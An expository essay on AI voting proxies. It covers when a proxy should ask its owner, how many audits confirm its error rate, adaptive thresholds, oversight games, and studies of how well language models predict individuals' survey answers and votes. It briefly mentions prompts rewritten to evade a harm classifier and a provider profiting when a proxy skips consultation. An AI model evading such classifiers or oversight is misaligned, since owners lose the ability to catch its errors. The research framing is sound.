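Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the standard example of a bank that learns whether a customer repays only if it makes the loan. Medicine has an older version called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, the results misstate how accurate the original diagnosis was across all patients. Marta has the same problem when she judges her proxy by its check-backs.

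### What check-backs tell the owner

In the example of 200 questions, a proxy with a threshold of 0.95 checks 100 of its guesses with its owner and decides the other 100 without asking. It is right on 75 of the guesses it checks and 98 of those it doesn't.

Suppose Marta wants to estimate $\theta$, the share of guesses that are right, and starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $s$ right guesses and $f$ wrong ones, the probability of that record is proportional to $\theta^s(1-\theta)^f$, and Bayes' rule gives her a Beta distribution:

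$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1+s,\;1+f), \qquad \text{mean}=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

Each right guess adds one to the first number, and each wrong guess adds one to the second. After nine right guesses the mean is 91%, and one wrong guess then lowers it to 83%. After 75 right guesses and 25 wrong ones, the mean is 74.5%, and another wrong guess lowers it by less than a point. Real people may not update this way.

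With 75 right and 25 wrong, Marta can be 95% sure that $\theta$ lies between roughly 66% and 82%. That is a sound estimate for the guesses she sees, but the silent decisions are 98% accurate. More check-backs would make her estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't apply to the silent decisions.

She could just as easily trust the proxy too much. If only 60% of the decisions it made without asking were right, she would still see 75 right guesses in 100, because the check-backs would be the same. The share of right guesses she sees also depends on the threshold. At 0.85, the proxy asks only about the 40 hardest questions, and she sees it get 60% of them right. If it asked about everything, she would see it get 86.5% right. So a proxy can look worse to its owner only because she let it decide more by itself.

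Check-backs are still good evidence about how the proxy would perform with a lower threshold. Marta has answered 60 questions on which the proxy was 85% confident, and it was right on 51, so she can expect similar accuracy if she lets it decide such questions itself. For the decisions it already makes without her, she needs a second Beta distribution, which she should update only from audits.

### How many audits

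Suppose Marta wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of silent decisions are wrong. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of $n$ random audits finding no error would be $0.95^n$. This first falls below 5% at $n=59$:

$$0.95^{58}=0.051,\qquad 0.95^{59}=0.048.$$

She therefore needs 59 audits without an error. If she audits a random tenth of silent decisions, the proxy must make about 590 of them. At 50% coverage, that takes about 1,180 questions in total, almost six times as many as in the example. For 90% confidence, 45 audits without an error are enough.

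Drug regulators face the same problem when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes their "rule of 3", which puts the upper 95% limit on the risk at $3/n$ when none of $n$ patients has the side effect. For 59 audits, the rule gives 5.1%, close to the exact answer.

A good proxy will often fail this test. With a true silent error rate of 2%, it gets through 59 audits without an error only 30% of the time. Marta can allow an error or two if she decides this in advance and does more audits:

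| Errors allowed | Audits needed | Silent decisions at a 10% audit rate | Chance that a proxy with 2% errors passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 590 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 930 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 1,240 | 55% |

These numbers hold only if she recognises every error she audits. If she would approve half of the wrong votes, 59 clean audits support only the claim that under 10% of the proxy's votes are wrong. In an audit, she should therefore answer the question herself before seeing the proxy's answer.

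The decisions an owner reviews also have to be chosen at random to show how common errors are. Habermolt's weekly email instead picks out the most suspicious action, which probably finds more errors per message than random audits would but cannot give an overall error rate.

For ballots, it makes sense to check before the vote. The proxy picks some confident guesses at random and asks Marta about them anyway, which gives her the same information as an audit and lets her stop a wrong vote. Either way, she answers one question per check. She considers twenty questions as bad as one wrong vote, so 59 checks are as bad as about three wrong votes, while only two errors are expected among the 100 silent decisions in the example. If the proxy is as accurate as its stated confidence implies, confirming this is worse for her than the errors themselves. The checks are worthwhile if the proxy is much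 less accurate than that, or if she will rely on the result for many more decisions.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

An owner could also skip the estimate and adjust the threshold after each result. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed such a rule for forecasts that give a range of values. When the true value falls outside the range, the next ranges get wider, and when it falls inside, they get slightly narrower. In tests on stock price volatility, the adjusted ranges contained the true value close to the target of 90% of the time over two-year windows, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, when fixed ranges failed.

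For a proxy, let $\tau_t$ be the consultation threshold at question $t$ and $r$ the target error rate. Set $e_t=1$ if the proxy makes a silent error on question $t$, and $e_t=0$ if it decides correctly or asks. After each question,

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\gamma(e_t-r),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $r=0.05$, an error raises the threshold 19 times as far as any other outcome lowers it.

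The long-run bound takes three steps to prove.

1. Adding up the updates over $T$ questions gives $\tau_{T+1}=\tau_1+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r)$.
2. The threshold never exceeds $1+\gamma(1-r)$. Whenever it is above 1, the proxy asks about everything, so it makes no silent error and the threshold falls. It can get above 1 only by a single upward step from 1 or below, and that step is $\gamma(1-r)$.
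3. Putting this limit into the sum and dividing by $\gamma T$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\;\le\; r+\frac{1-\tau_1+\gamma(1-r)}{\gamma T}.$$

The last term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The proof does not require the proxy's confidence to be calibrated, or Marta's questions and opinions to stay the same.

Gibbs and Candès also prove that the error rate can't settle below the target, because their method at its boldest setting gives an empty range, which is always wrong. But a proxy that acts on everything may be right every time. Its threshold could then fall far below zero and take a long time to recover when Marta changes her mind, so it needs a floor. The floor doesn't weaken the upper bound, since it can only make the threshold higher than the sum in step 1. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) develops the general approach of adjusting decisions directly in this way and tests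 it in simulations of robot navigation, stock trading and manufacturing.

Marta's 200 questions are few for such a rule. With $r=0.05$, a starting threshold of 0.95 and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound after 200 questions is 10.5%. The threshold would need 400 questions without an error to fall from 0.95 to 0.85. With a step size of 0.05, the bound is 6%, but a single error raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9975, and the proxy then asks about everything in the example until the threshold comes down again.

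The bound limits errors per question, including the questions the proxy asks, whereas the cap in the previous section limited errors per silent decision. Dividing the error rate per question by coverage, the share of questions the proxy decides itself, gives the silent error rate. A 5% error rate per question is a 10% silent error rate if the proxy decides half of the questions, and 50% if it decides a tenth of them. In the example, the threshold would hover around 0.85, with about 10 errors in 153 silent decisions, or 6.5%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also notes that the guarantee holds only on average over the whole stream, so all of Marta's errors could fall on tax measures.

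If the proxy updates the threshold only after silent decisions, the same proof bounds the silent error rate, but an error can push the threshold above every confidence the proxy reports. With the larger step size, one error is enough when the threshold is at 0.95. The proxy would then make no more silent decisions, so the threshold would never come down.

### When only audits reveal errors

A bigger problem with the rule is that the proxy doesn't know $e_t$. Stock prices are published every day, but Marta doesn't report how she would have voted on each question. If the proxy counts every unaudited decision as correct and audits a tenth of them, it sees only a tenth of its errors. It could then be wrong on 50% of all questions and still appear to meet a 5% target.

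The remedy is to give each discovered error more weight. If the proxy audits each silent decision with probability $h$, replace $e_t$ with

$$\hat e_t=\begin{cases}1/h & \text{if an audit finds an error,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An error has probability $h$ of being worth $1/h$, so $\hat e_t$ equals $e_t$ on average. The largest upward step is now $\gamma(1/h-r)$, and the same proof gives

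$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\right]\le r+\frac{1-\tau_1+\gamma(1/h-r)}{\gamma T}.$$

This bound holds on average over the random choice of audits and may fail for an unlucky owner. It is also looser: with 10% audits and a step size of 0.05, the bound after 200 questions is 10.5%, compared with 6% when Marta sees every error. One discovered error raises the threshold by almost 0.5, and bringing it back takes 199 more questions, nearly as many as in her whole record. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends Gibbs and Candès's method to the same kind of intermittent feedback, for robots that see an expert's action only some of the time.

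*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that nobody ever checks a decision after the fact. On each question, the system either gives a set of possible answers or asks for the right one. It asks at random, on a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of the questions, and uses those answers to estimate how every candidate threshold would have done. The user chooses a level $\beta$, and the share of questions on which the system gives a set containing the truth is then on average at least $\beta$ minus a term that shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$.

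Skalse and colleagues tested their system on classifying harmful prompts to language models. The underlying classifier got 79% of ordinary prompts right and 59% of prompts rewritten to evade it. The system asked about roughly 5% of the prompts and needed only somewhat larger sets than Gibbs and Candès's method, which saw every answer. They also prove that choosing the questions cleverly instead of at random cannot improve the guarantee in the worst case.

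However, the guarantee is almost useless for one person. With the 32 candidate thresholds used in that comparison, the subtracted term is 81 percentage points after 200 questions and falls below 5 points only after more than 800,000. A proxy also can't cast a vote from a set that contains both "yes" and "no". The practical results were much better than the bound, so the method may suit a company that monitors millions of prompts, but Marta can't use the theory to judge how well her own proxy is doing.

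### Asking to avoid irreversible mistakes

An average error rate is the wrong target if one mistake can ruin everything. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can query a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. The product is a much stricter measure than the average, since an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

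Their first theorem, a negative result, shows that if the agent queries on a vanishing share of steps, its chance of catastrophe approaches certainty in the worst case, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe. The proof divides the situations into many small regions and picks the safe action in each one independently, so the agent can't use an answer from one region to infer the safe action in another. An agent with too few queries must guess in most regions.

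The positive theorem needs two assumptions. The first, "local generalisation", is that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation causes a loss of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The second is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It queries the mentor at random, and also whenever the situation is too far from every answered case in which the mentor chose the action the agent would take. The distance rule resembles the similarity measure in Maes and Kozierok's mail agent, and the random queries serve as audits.

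With situations described by $n$ numbers, the agent's shortfall against the mentor and its number of queries grow no faster than roughly

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

The shortfall and the share of steps with a query both go to zero, so the agent eventually becomes safe and self-sufficient. How long this takes depends heavily on $n$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of queries falls to 10% after a million steps if $n=1$, and after $10^{42}$ steps if $n=10$. These are upper limits, and a real system might need far fewer queries, but even ten numbers would describe a ballot measure only crudely.

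Local generalisation is also doubtful for votes. It assumes that a mistake in a familiar-looking situation will do little harm, but a vote is either the one Marta wanted or its opposite. The theorem fits cases where harm comes in degrees, such as a purchase that costs slightly too much. The 2024 paper shows that if every mismatch with the mentor counts as a catastrophe, no agent can succeed, even with simple policies.

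Later work extended the result to agents whose actions change their future situation. Such an agent faces a choice where one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which without trying. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. With a mentor and local generalisation, the agent's average shortfall per step against the mentor can go to zero, and so can its rate of queries. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses Bayesian reasoning instead. Its agent hands control to a mentor when it expects a very bad outcome, and otherwise makes exploratory queries on only about $T^{2/3}\log T$ of its first $T$ steps.

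An agent without a mentor can still abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows that abstaining is enough when situations come from one fixed distribution, but not when every situation is far from anything familiar. If a proxy's owner doesn't answer, abstaining is therefore a reasonable fallback on routine matters, but the proxy learns nothing about new ones by doing so.

### Proxy and owner adjusting to each other

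In all these models the owner answers whenever the proxy asks, but a real owner also decides how much attention to give. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets both sides learn. At each step the agent chooses to "play" or "ask" while the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent asks but the human trusts it, the action goes ahead unexamined, much as when Marta approves a guess without reading it.

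Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting, the human does not lose. The theorem assumes that the game has a "potential", a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. It also assumes that, apart from the potential, the human does not benefit from being asked, which they call the ask-burden assumption. Any gain to the agent then raises the potential, which also raises the human's payoff.

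The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then almost true by definition, because whatever helps one player helps the other. A second theorem is more informative. If some pair of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, then the pair that does so with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can save effort by changing strategy alone without making the outcome unsafe.

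Small conflicts of interest can add up over time. If the private part of each player's reward is at most 0.01 per step and future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the human could lose up to 4 units of reward under the guarantee. That is 40 times the penalty for asking one question in the first experiment. A provider would create such a conflict if it earned slightly more when the proxy acted without asking.

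In the first experiment, an agent crossed a grid in which lava had appeared after its training. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, while interventions fell from about half of the steps to 28%. The second experiment used 144 scenarios of AI assistants with tools such as email and payments. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the human learned to oversee at 99.8% of the risky points and 2.7% of the safe ones.

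The "human" in the second experiment was another copy of the same language model, so these figures aren't evidence of how people would behave. The training also avoided the problem of missing feedback, because both players lost reward whenever an unsafe action went through, even if the agent hadn't asked. Marta's proxy, by contrast, isn't penalized for an error that nobody notices.

The ask-burden assumption also fits her badly. Check-backs teach her how good the proxy is, and they may keep her thinking about politics. If being asked is valuable to her in itself, a proxy that asks less can save them both effort and still leave her worse off, unless the shared reward includes that value.

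### Corrections go out of date

Old corrections can mislead a proxy once the owner's views change. Suppose after two years of potholes, Marta decides that some tax rises are worth it. Her proxy has a consistent record of her opposing them, so it is confident enough to vote against one without asking her.

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, call this state "confidently wrong". They prove that an agent that asks only when it is unsure, and never learns from feedback after acting, keeps making mistakes at a constant rate when preferences change. If the agent learns from the user's correction after its first mistake, it makes at most one mistake per change. Clarifying questions instead fill gaps in what the agent knows. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the remaining chance of an error.

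The proof shows that confident guesses need checks, but the checks can come before the action. A random check-back before a vote would also have revealed Marta's new view of taxes. One mistake per change of view is optimistic for a voting proxy, because the owner may not notice the mistake at once. If she audits a tenth of silent decisions and notices errors no other way, the proxy will have cast ten wrong votes on average by the time she finds one, provided the subject comes up that often.

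The content of a correction matters too. Marta's remark about the existing library budget taught the proxy more than a plain no would have. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a human who knows what is wanted signals to an assistant who doesn't. If there are more possible preferences than signals, and the preference can change at each step in response to their past actions, no learning method works in some games. With only two signals, the pair can lose at least a sixth of a point per step, no matter how long they play. Marta's opinions are far more stable, but a proxy that accepts only "yes" and "no" still misses her reasons, which it could use on the next measure.

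She could limit the damage from old corrections by counting only recent evidence, but that would leave her with less evidence. If the 200 questions take four years and her views on a subject usually last two, the proxy makes about 50 silent decisions before her evidence goes out of date. Even if she audited all of them, so that the proxy saved her no questions, and found no errors, she would be nine audits short of the 59 she needs.

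## Tests of how well a model predicts one person's answers

The proxy in the running example guesses right on 173 of Marta's 200 questions, or 86.5%. Researchers have compared models' guesses with the real answers of thousands of people, and the results range from encouraging to barely better than guesses made without knowing anything about the person. Most of the variation seems to come from the kind of question, but some comes from how researchers score a guess.

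### Scoring a guess

The simplest score is the share of guesses that match the answer exactly. For answers on a scale, researchers often give credit for near misses. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, divide the average miss by the length of the scale and subtract the result from one:

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\text{average of }|\text{guess}-\text{answer}|}{\text{range}}.$$

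On a scale from 1 to 7, a guess of 6 for an answer of 5 scores $1-1/6$, or 0.83. Another score is the correlation across people between the model's guesses and the actual answers, computed separately for each question. It is high if the model guesses higher for the people who gave higher answers.

Suppose Marta and four neighbours rate Sunday opening from 1 to 7, and three models guess their ratings.

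| | Marta | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Exact matches | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 60% | 0.93 | none |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20% | 0.87 | 0 |
| Model C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0% | 0.83 | 1 |

Model A has the highest accuracy although it makes the same guess for everyone. Model B gets the group's average and spread exactly right but assigns the answers to the wrong people. Model C has the lowest accuracy because each of its guesses is one point too low, but it reproduces every difference between the neighbours.

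If Marta's views are typical, Model A would work well for her, because a decision made without asking her is right or wrong regardless of how the model reached it. It would do badly on questions where she disagrees with most people, and those are where she most needs a proxy of her own.

Researchers can also calculate the correlation across questions for one person. A high correlation is easier to get this way, because a model can reach it using only information about which statements are popular in general.

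People are not fully consistent in their own answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues asked 1,052 American adults the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart. Their answers matched 79.5% of the time. Researchers call this test-retest agreement, and they often divide a model's accuracy by it to get a "normalised" figure.

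Test-retest agreement is a useful benchmark, but a proxy's accuracy can exceed it. Suppose Marta is torn on a measure and would say yes on 80% of days. Two independent answers from her would agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, while a proxy that always guesses yes would be right 80% of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be $0.8/0.68$, or about 118%.

Because of this inconsistency, a proxy that repeated Marta's answer from two weeks earlier would fail about a fifth of its audits on questions like those in the survey, so those audits could never confirm a 5% cap. Many of the survey questions offered more than two answers, and yes-or-no votes probably change less. Still, the inconsistency is another reason to check confident guesses just before a vote rather than weeks after it.

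### Interviews, surveys and the commonest answer

In an early test in 2023, Christopher Small and colleagues gave a language model people's earlier votes on policy statements and had it predict their votes on new ones. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes those predictions as accurate and well calibrated.

Park and colleagues' first version followed in 2024. They built an agent for each participant from a two-hour interview and tested it on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives their main results as a normalised accuracy of about 85% with interviews and about 70% with demographics alone. The 85% is relative to the participants' own consistency, so the agents were right considerably less than 85% of the time.

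The current revision uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and reports plain accuracy on 150 survey questions. It also includes the baseline that matters most for a proxy, guessing the most common answer to each question for everyone. The last column below shows how much of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency each method closes.

| Basis for the guess | Exact matches | Share of the gap closed |
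|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with an open model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answer, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

Guessing the most common answer gives a normalised accuracy of 75% without any information about the individual. Adding demographics improves accuracy very little, but adding interviews and survey answers improves it a lot, which is good evidence that a model can learn something about a particular person's opinions.

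Park and colleagues withheld each target question and removed questions that overlapped heavily with others or with the interview. Participants still stated the answer to about one question in ten during the interview and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The full two-hour interview may not be necessary, since accuracy was 67.1% with a random fifth of the transcript, which keeps about three-quarters of the full transcript's gain over demographics.

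The open model in the table, Qwen3.5-27B, had a further advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. A provider with many owners could do the same for a ballot measure if enough of them had already answered it.

Participants also played five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share, but their interview and survey answers did not help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations with both kinds of answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations with demographics and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. A person's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The survey results are therefore weak support for letting a proxy donate on its owner's behalf.

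### Questions unlike the earlier ones

Peng and colleagues ran a harder test using "digital twins", models that imitate a specific person. They built each twin by giving a language model one participant's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. The researchers compared the answers of the 1,784 people who took part with their twins' answers to the same questions.

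| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers made no significant difference to accuracy once the model had the demographics. An accuracy of 0.75 is only 0.12 higher than the 0.63 that random answers score. The 500 answers raised the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' results were thus much like Model A's in the small example.

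The two studies' results may be compatible, because Park and colleagues predicted answers to one survey partly from other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. More than half of the 500 answers came from personality tests, which may have little bearing on whether someone would share a news article. The studies also used different models and scores. Predicting Marta's library vote is probably more like Park's test, since she has voted on library spending before, while predicting her vote on a subject new to her is more like Peng's.

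The dataset behind the twins is public, and later studies have used it with other models. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on 17 tasks and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than chance could produce. Correlations across questions for one person were medium to large, which would fit if the models mainly captured which answers are popular.

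The guesses were also too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. Any imperfect predictor that keeps its guesses near the average will do this to some extent, but it means that owners with strong views get the worst guesses. The twins were more rational than people, too. In a scenario about accepting a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse, while the five models with reported rates refused in 0.2% to 9.4% of cases.

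Zhang and Ma found that the answers most relevant to a personality trait predicted it nearly as well as everything known about the person, while demographics alone did worse. If this carries over to politics, a few of Marta's past answers about taxes would be more useful to her proxy than a long account of her life, and check-backs supply such answers. In a survey repeated during the Covid-19 pandemic, giving the models the date and recent events hardly changed their accuracy, so news would not replace these answers, and it seems unwise to count on a proxy to work out how events have changed its owner's mind.

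Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked whether digital twins could replace some of the people in an experiment. They rebuilt 12 behavioural studies from the same dataset and added one on how partisans think the other party sees them, where party identity should make prediction easier. The twins could reproduce average effects but carried little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal data improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people a study needs. A pollster can correct a wrong average with a small human sample, but the average is no use to Marta, who needs a model that captures how she differs from it.

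### Votes on policy, and whose votes

In 2024, Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo published a test of Hidalgo's augmented democracy, which Gudiño-Rosero also reports in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, and three others predicted about 70%.

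The baseline was a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing voters always pick proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants' choices of Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. When both proposals came from the same programme, the rule could not make a prediction, and the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

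So political orientation alone misses a good deal, which supports letting people vote on separate policies. The result is weaker evidence for a personal proxy, because the models received a demographic description of each test participant but none of that person's earlier choices. They could beat the bundle rule partly by learning which proposals the other volunteers liked. A rule that always picked the more popular proposal would be a tougher baseline.

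All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people better than others. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, show how a good average can hide such unevenness. They gave two models the demographics, ideology and political interest of respondents to a large American election survey and had them predict whether each person voted Democratic or Republican for president. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right for 84.8% of 5,141 voters, and the overall Democratic share it predicted was only 3.1 points off.

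However, Claude's predicted Democratic share was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, so it predicted a gender gap about three times as large as the real one. The largest error for any racial group was 13.5 points, for Native American voters, though the sample had only 89 of them. Errors in the same direction do more damage than random ones because they don't cancel out when many proxies vote.

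Leaving a label out of the profile sometimes helped. Removing gender cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%, and removing education cut its largest education error by 64%, with almost no change in accuracy. But removing race raised the average racial error by about 40%, and the predicted Democratic share of Black voters went from nearly exact to 18.5 points too low. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial community doubled the largest racial error in 2020 to 25.8 points. A provider would therefore have to test each of these choices, because giving the model less information or asking it to be fair doesn't always make its guesses fairer.

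Richer personal data looks like a better way to narrow accuracy gaps between groups. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points with demographics and 5.2 points with interview and survey answers. The participants' own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between these groups, so there may be little room to narrow the gap further. However, interviews alone widened the accuracy gap between racial groups.

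Voting advice shows a related bias. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and had it recommend a party to each voter. For just under 70% of them, Gemini picked the same party as a standard model that weighs the distance between voter and party on each issue. For a slim majority, it picked a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and the benefit was greatest among people with little interest in politics. But it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the standard model did and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW, a bias that voters could not have noticed from their own recommendation alone.

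### Whether confident guesses are right more often

The simulation given both interview and survey answers was wrong on 27.2% of questions. Under the limit Kotte derived, a proxy with that error rate must ask its owner about at least 23% of questions to keep its error rate on the rest to 5%. How close a real proxy comes to that minimum depends on whether its confident guesses are right more often than its unsure ones.

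Few studies have measured how well a model predicts one person's answers. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test, which used AI twins of 88 people who answer surveys for pay. Each participant answered 25 demographic questions and three short surveys. GPT-4o then guessed their answers to 43 further questions on a seven-point scale, and the researchers measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to the number it chose. When confidence was above 75%, the twin answered for the participant. Otherwise, the participant answered. Participants later answered the questions the twin had answered for them, and saw its guess only after giving their own answer.

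| | Share of questions | Average confidence | Average miss, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the twin | 51.1% | 88.8% | 0.97 |
| Left to the participant | 48.9% | 51.0% | 1.47 |
| All | 100% | 70.4% | 1.22 |

The confident guesses missed by about a third less on average, so a confidence threshold is useful. But the confidence was too high, which follows from the table. If 88.8% of the settled answers had been exactly right, 11.2% would have been wrong. A miss on a seven-point scale can be at most six points, so the average miss could have been at most $0.112\times 6=0.67$. It was 0.97, which means that at least 16% of the answers were wrong. If the wrong answers missed by two points on average, almost half of all the answers were wrong.

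The ranking is somewhat informative, but the probabilities are unreliable. An owner could still use past answers to set a cap, but under the cost rule the proxy would make far too many decisions without asking. Chan and colleagues also chose the 75% threshold by trial, as roughly the best balance between accuracy and coverage, so it might perform somewhat worse on new questions.

The model may be confident mainly on questions that nearly everyone answers alike. The threshold would then separate easy questions from hard ones, and an owner with unusual views would get many more silent errors than the average over 88 people suggests. A researcher interviewed by Chan and colleagues wanted such a system to be "95% accurate, for everyone, not 99% for some and 89% for others". Checking whether the threshold works equally well for everyone would require comparing confidence with accuracy separately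 for each person, which takes many answers from each.

Another common way to measure confidence is to run the model several times and see whether it gives the same answer. Qi and colleagues ran each model five times per voter, and for 2020 Claude's five answers were unanimous for 99.6% of voters. Claude was wrong about 15.2% of all voters, so at least 14.9% of its unanimous predictions were wrong. A proxy that treated unanimity as confidence would have checked with almost no voters and caught almost none of its mistakes. Llama, the smaller model in the study, gave split answers for 10% to 16% of voters, but when it was wrong about a voter, it was usually wrong in most of its runs.

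By contrast, Small's vote predictions, which were based on people's earlier votes on similar statements, were reported to be well calibrated. That setting is closer to Marta's than a personality test is. Park and colleagues had the model state a probability for each possible answer for 200 participants and used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened. The score depends on both calibration and how well the model separates likely answers from unlikely ones, so an owner can't use a single Brier score to work out how many silent errors she would get above 85%.

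Calibration matters even more if the proxy doesn't have to pick a side. Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose AI representatives for people who own shares through mutual funds and rarely vote on company decisions. In a trial at the fund company Vanguard, only 2% of eligible investors picked a voting policy. The representative would estimate the probability that an investor supports a proposal, and the fund could split its votes based on the sum of these probabilities, weighted by investment. An investor with a probability of 72% would count as 0.72 in favour. Random errors in individual guesses would largely average out, but if the model gave 72% to people of whom only 60% agreed, the total would be 12 points too high. The researchers present this as a research agenda and suggest starting by comparing predictions with investors' real votes.

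### Relatives as proxies

Medicine has relied on human proxies for much longer. When a patient can't speak, doctors commonly ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, pooled 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates answered the same hypothetical questions about treatment. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment wishes with them.

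A model's 72.8% on survey questions is higher than this, but the two results are only loosely comparable because the questions were different and random guesses were right 35% of the time on the survey, compared with half of the time when a relative guesses whether a patient would accept or refuse a treatment. Comparison with the most common answer is more instructive. William Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that the most common preferences predicted older patients' choices about life support as well as their chosen surrogates did. Knowing someone for decades evidently doesn't guarantee knowing how they differ from others on a question they have never faced.

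In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a "personalized patient preference predictor", a language model trained on a patient's own writings and past decisions to help relatives with such choices. For medical decisions, it would also face the reverse of the mail agent's problem. The patient can't answer, so the proxy can't check back when a mistake matters most, and nobody can review the decision with her afterwards. The proxy would have to ask any questions while she is still well.

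### What the owner would say, or what serves her

These tests all count a guess as right if it matches what the person says. But an owner might prefer a proxy that votes for what is good for her, even if she would have chosen otherwise. Political theorists call a representative who votes as constituents would a delegate, and one who follows their own judgement of constituents' interests a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) compares the two roles in language models.

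They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters with detailed biographies. As delegates, four models predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As trustees, they scored how well off the voter would be, from 0 to 100, after a yes and after a no, in each of six five-year periods. One version of the trustee combined the scores with a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

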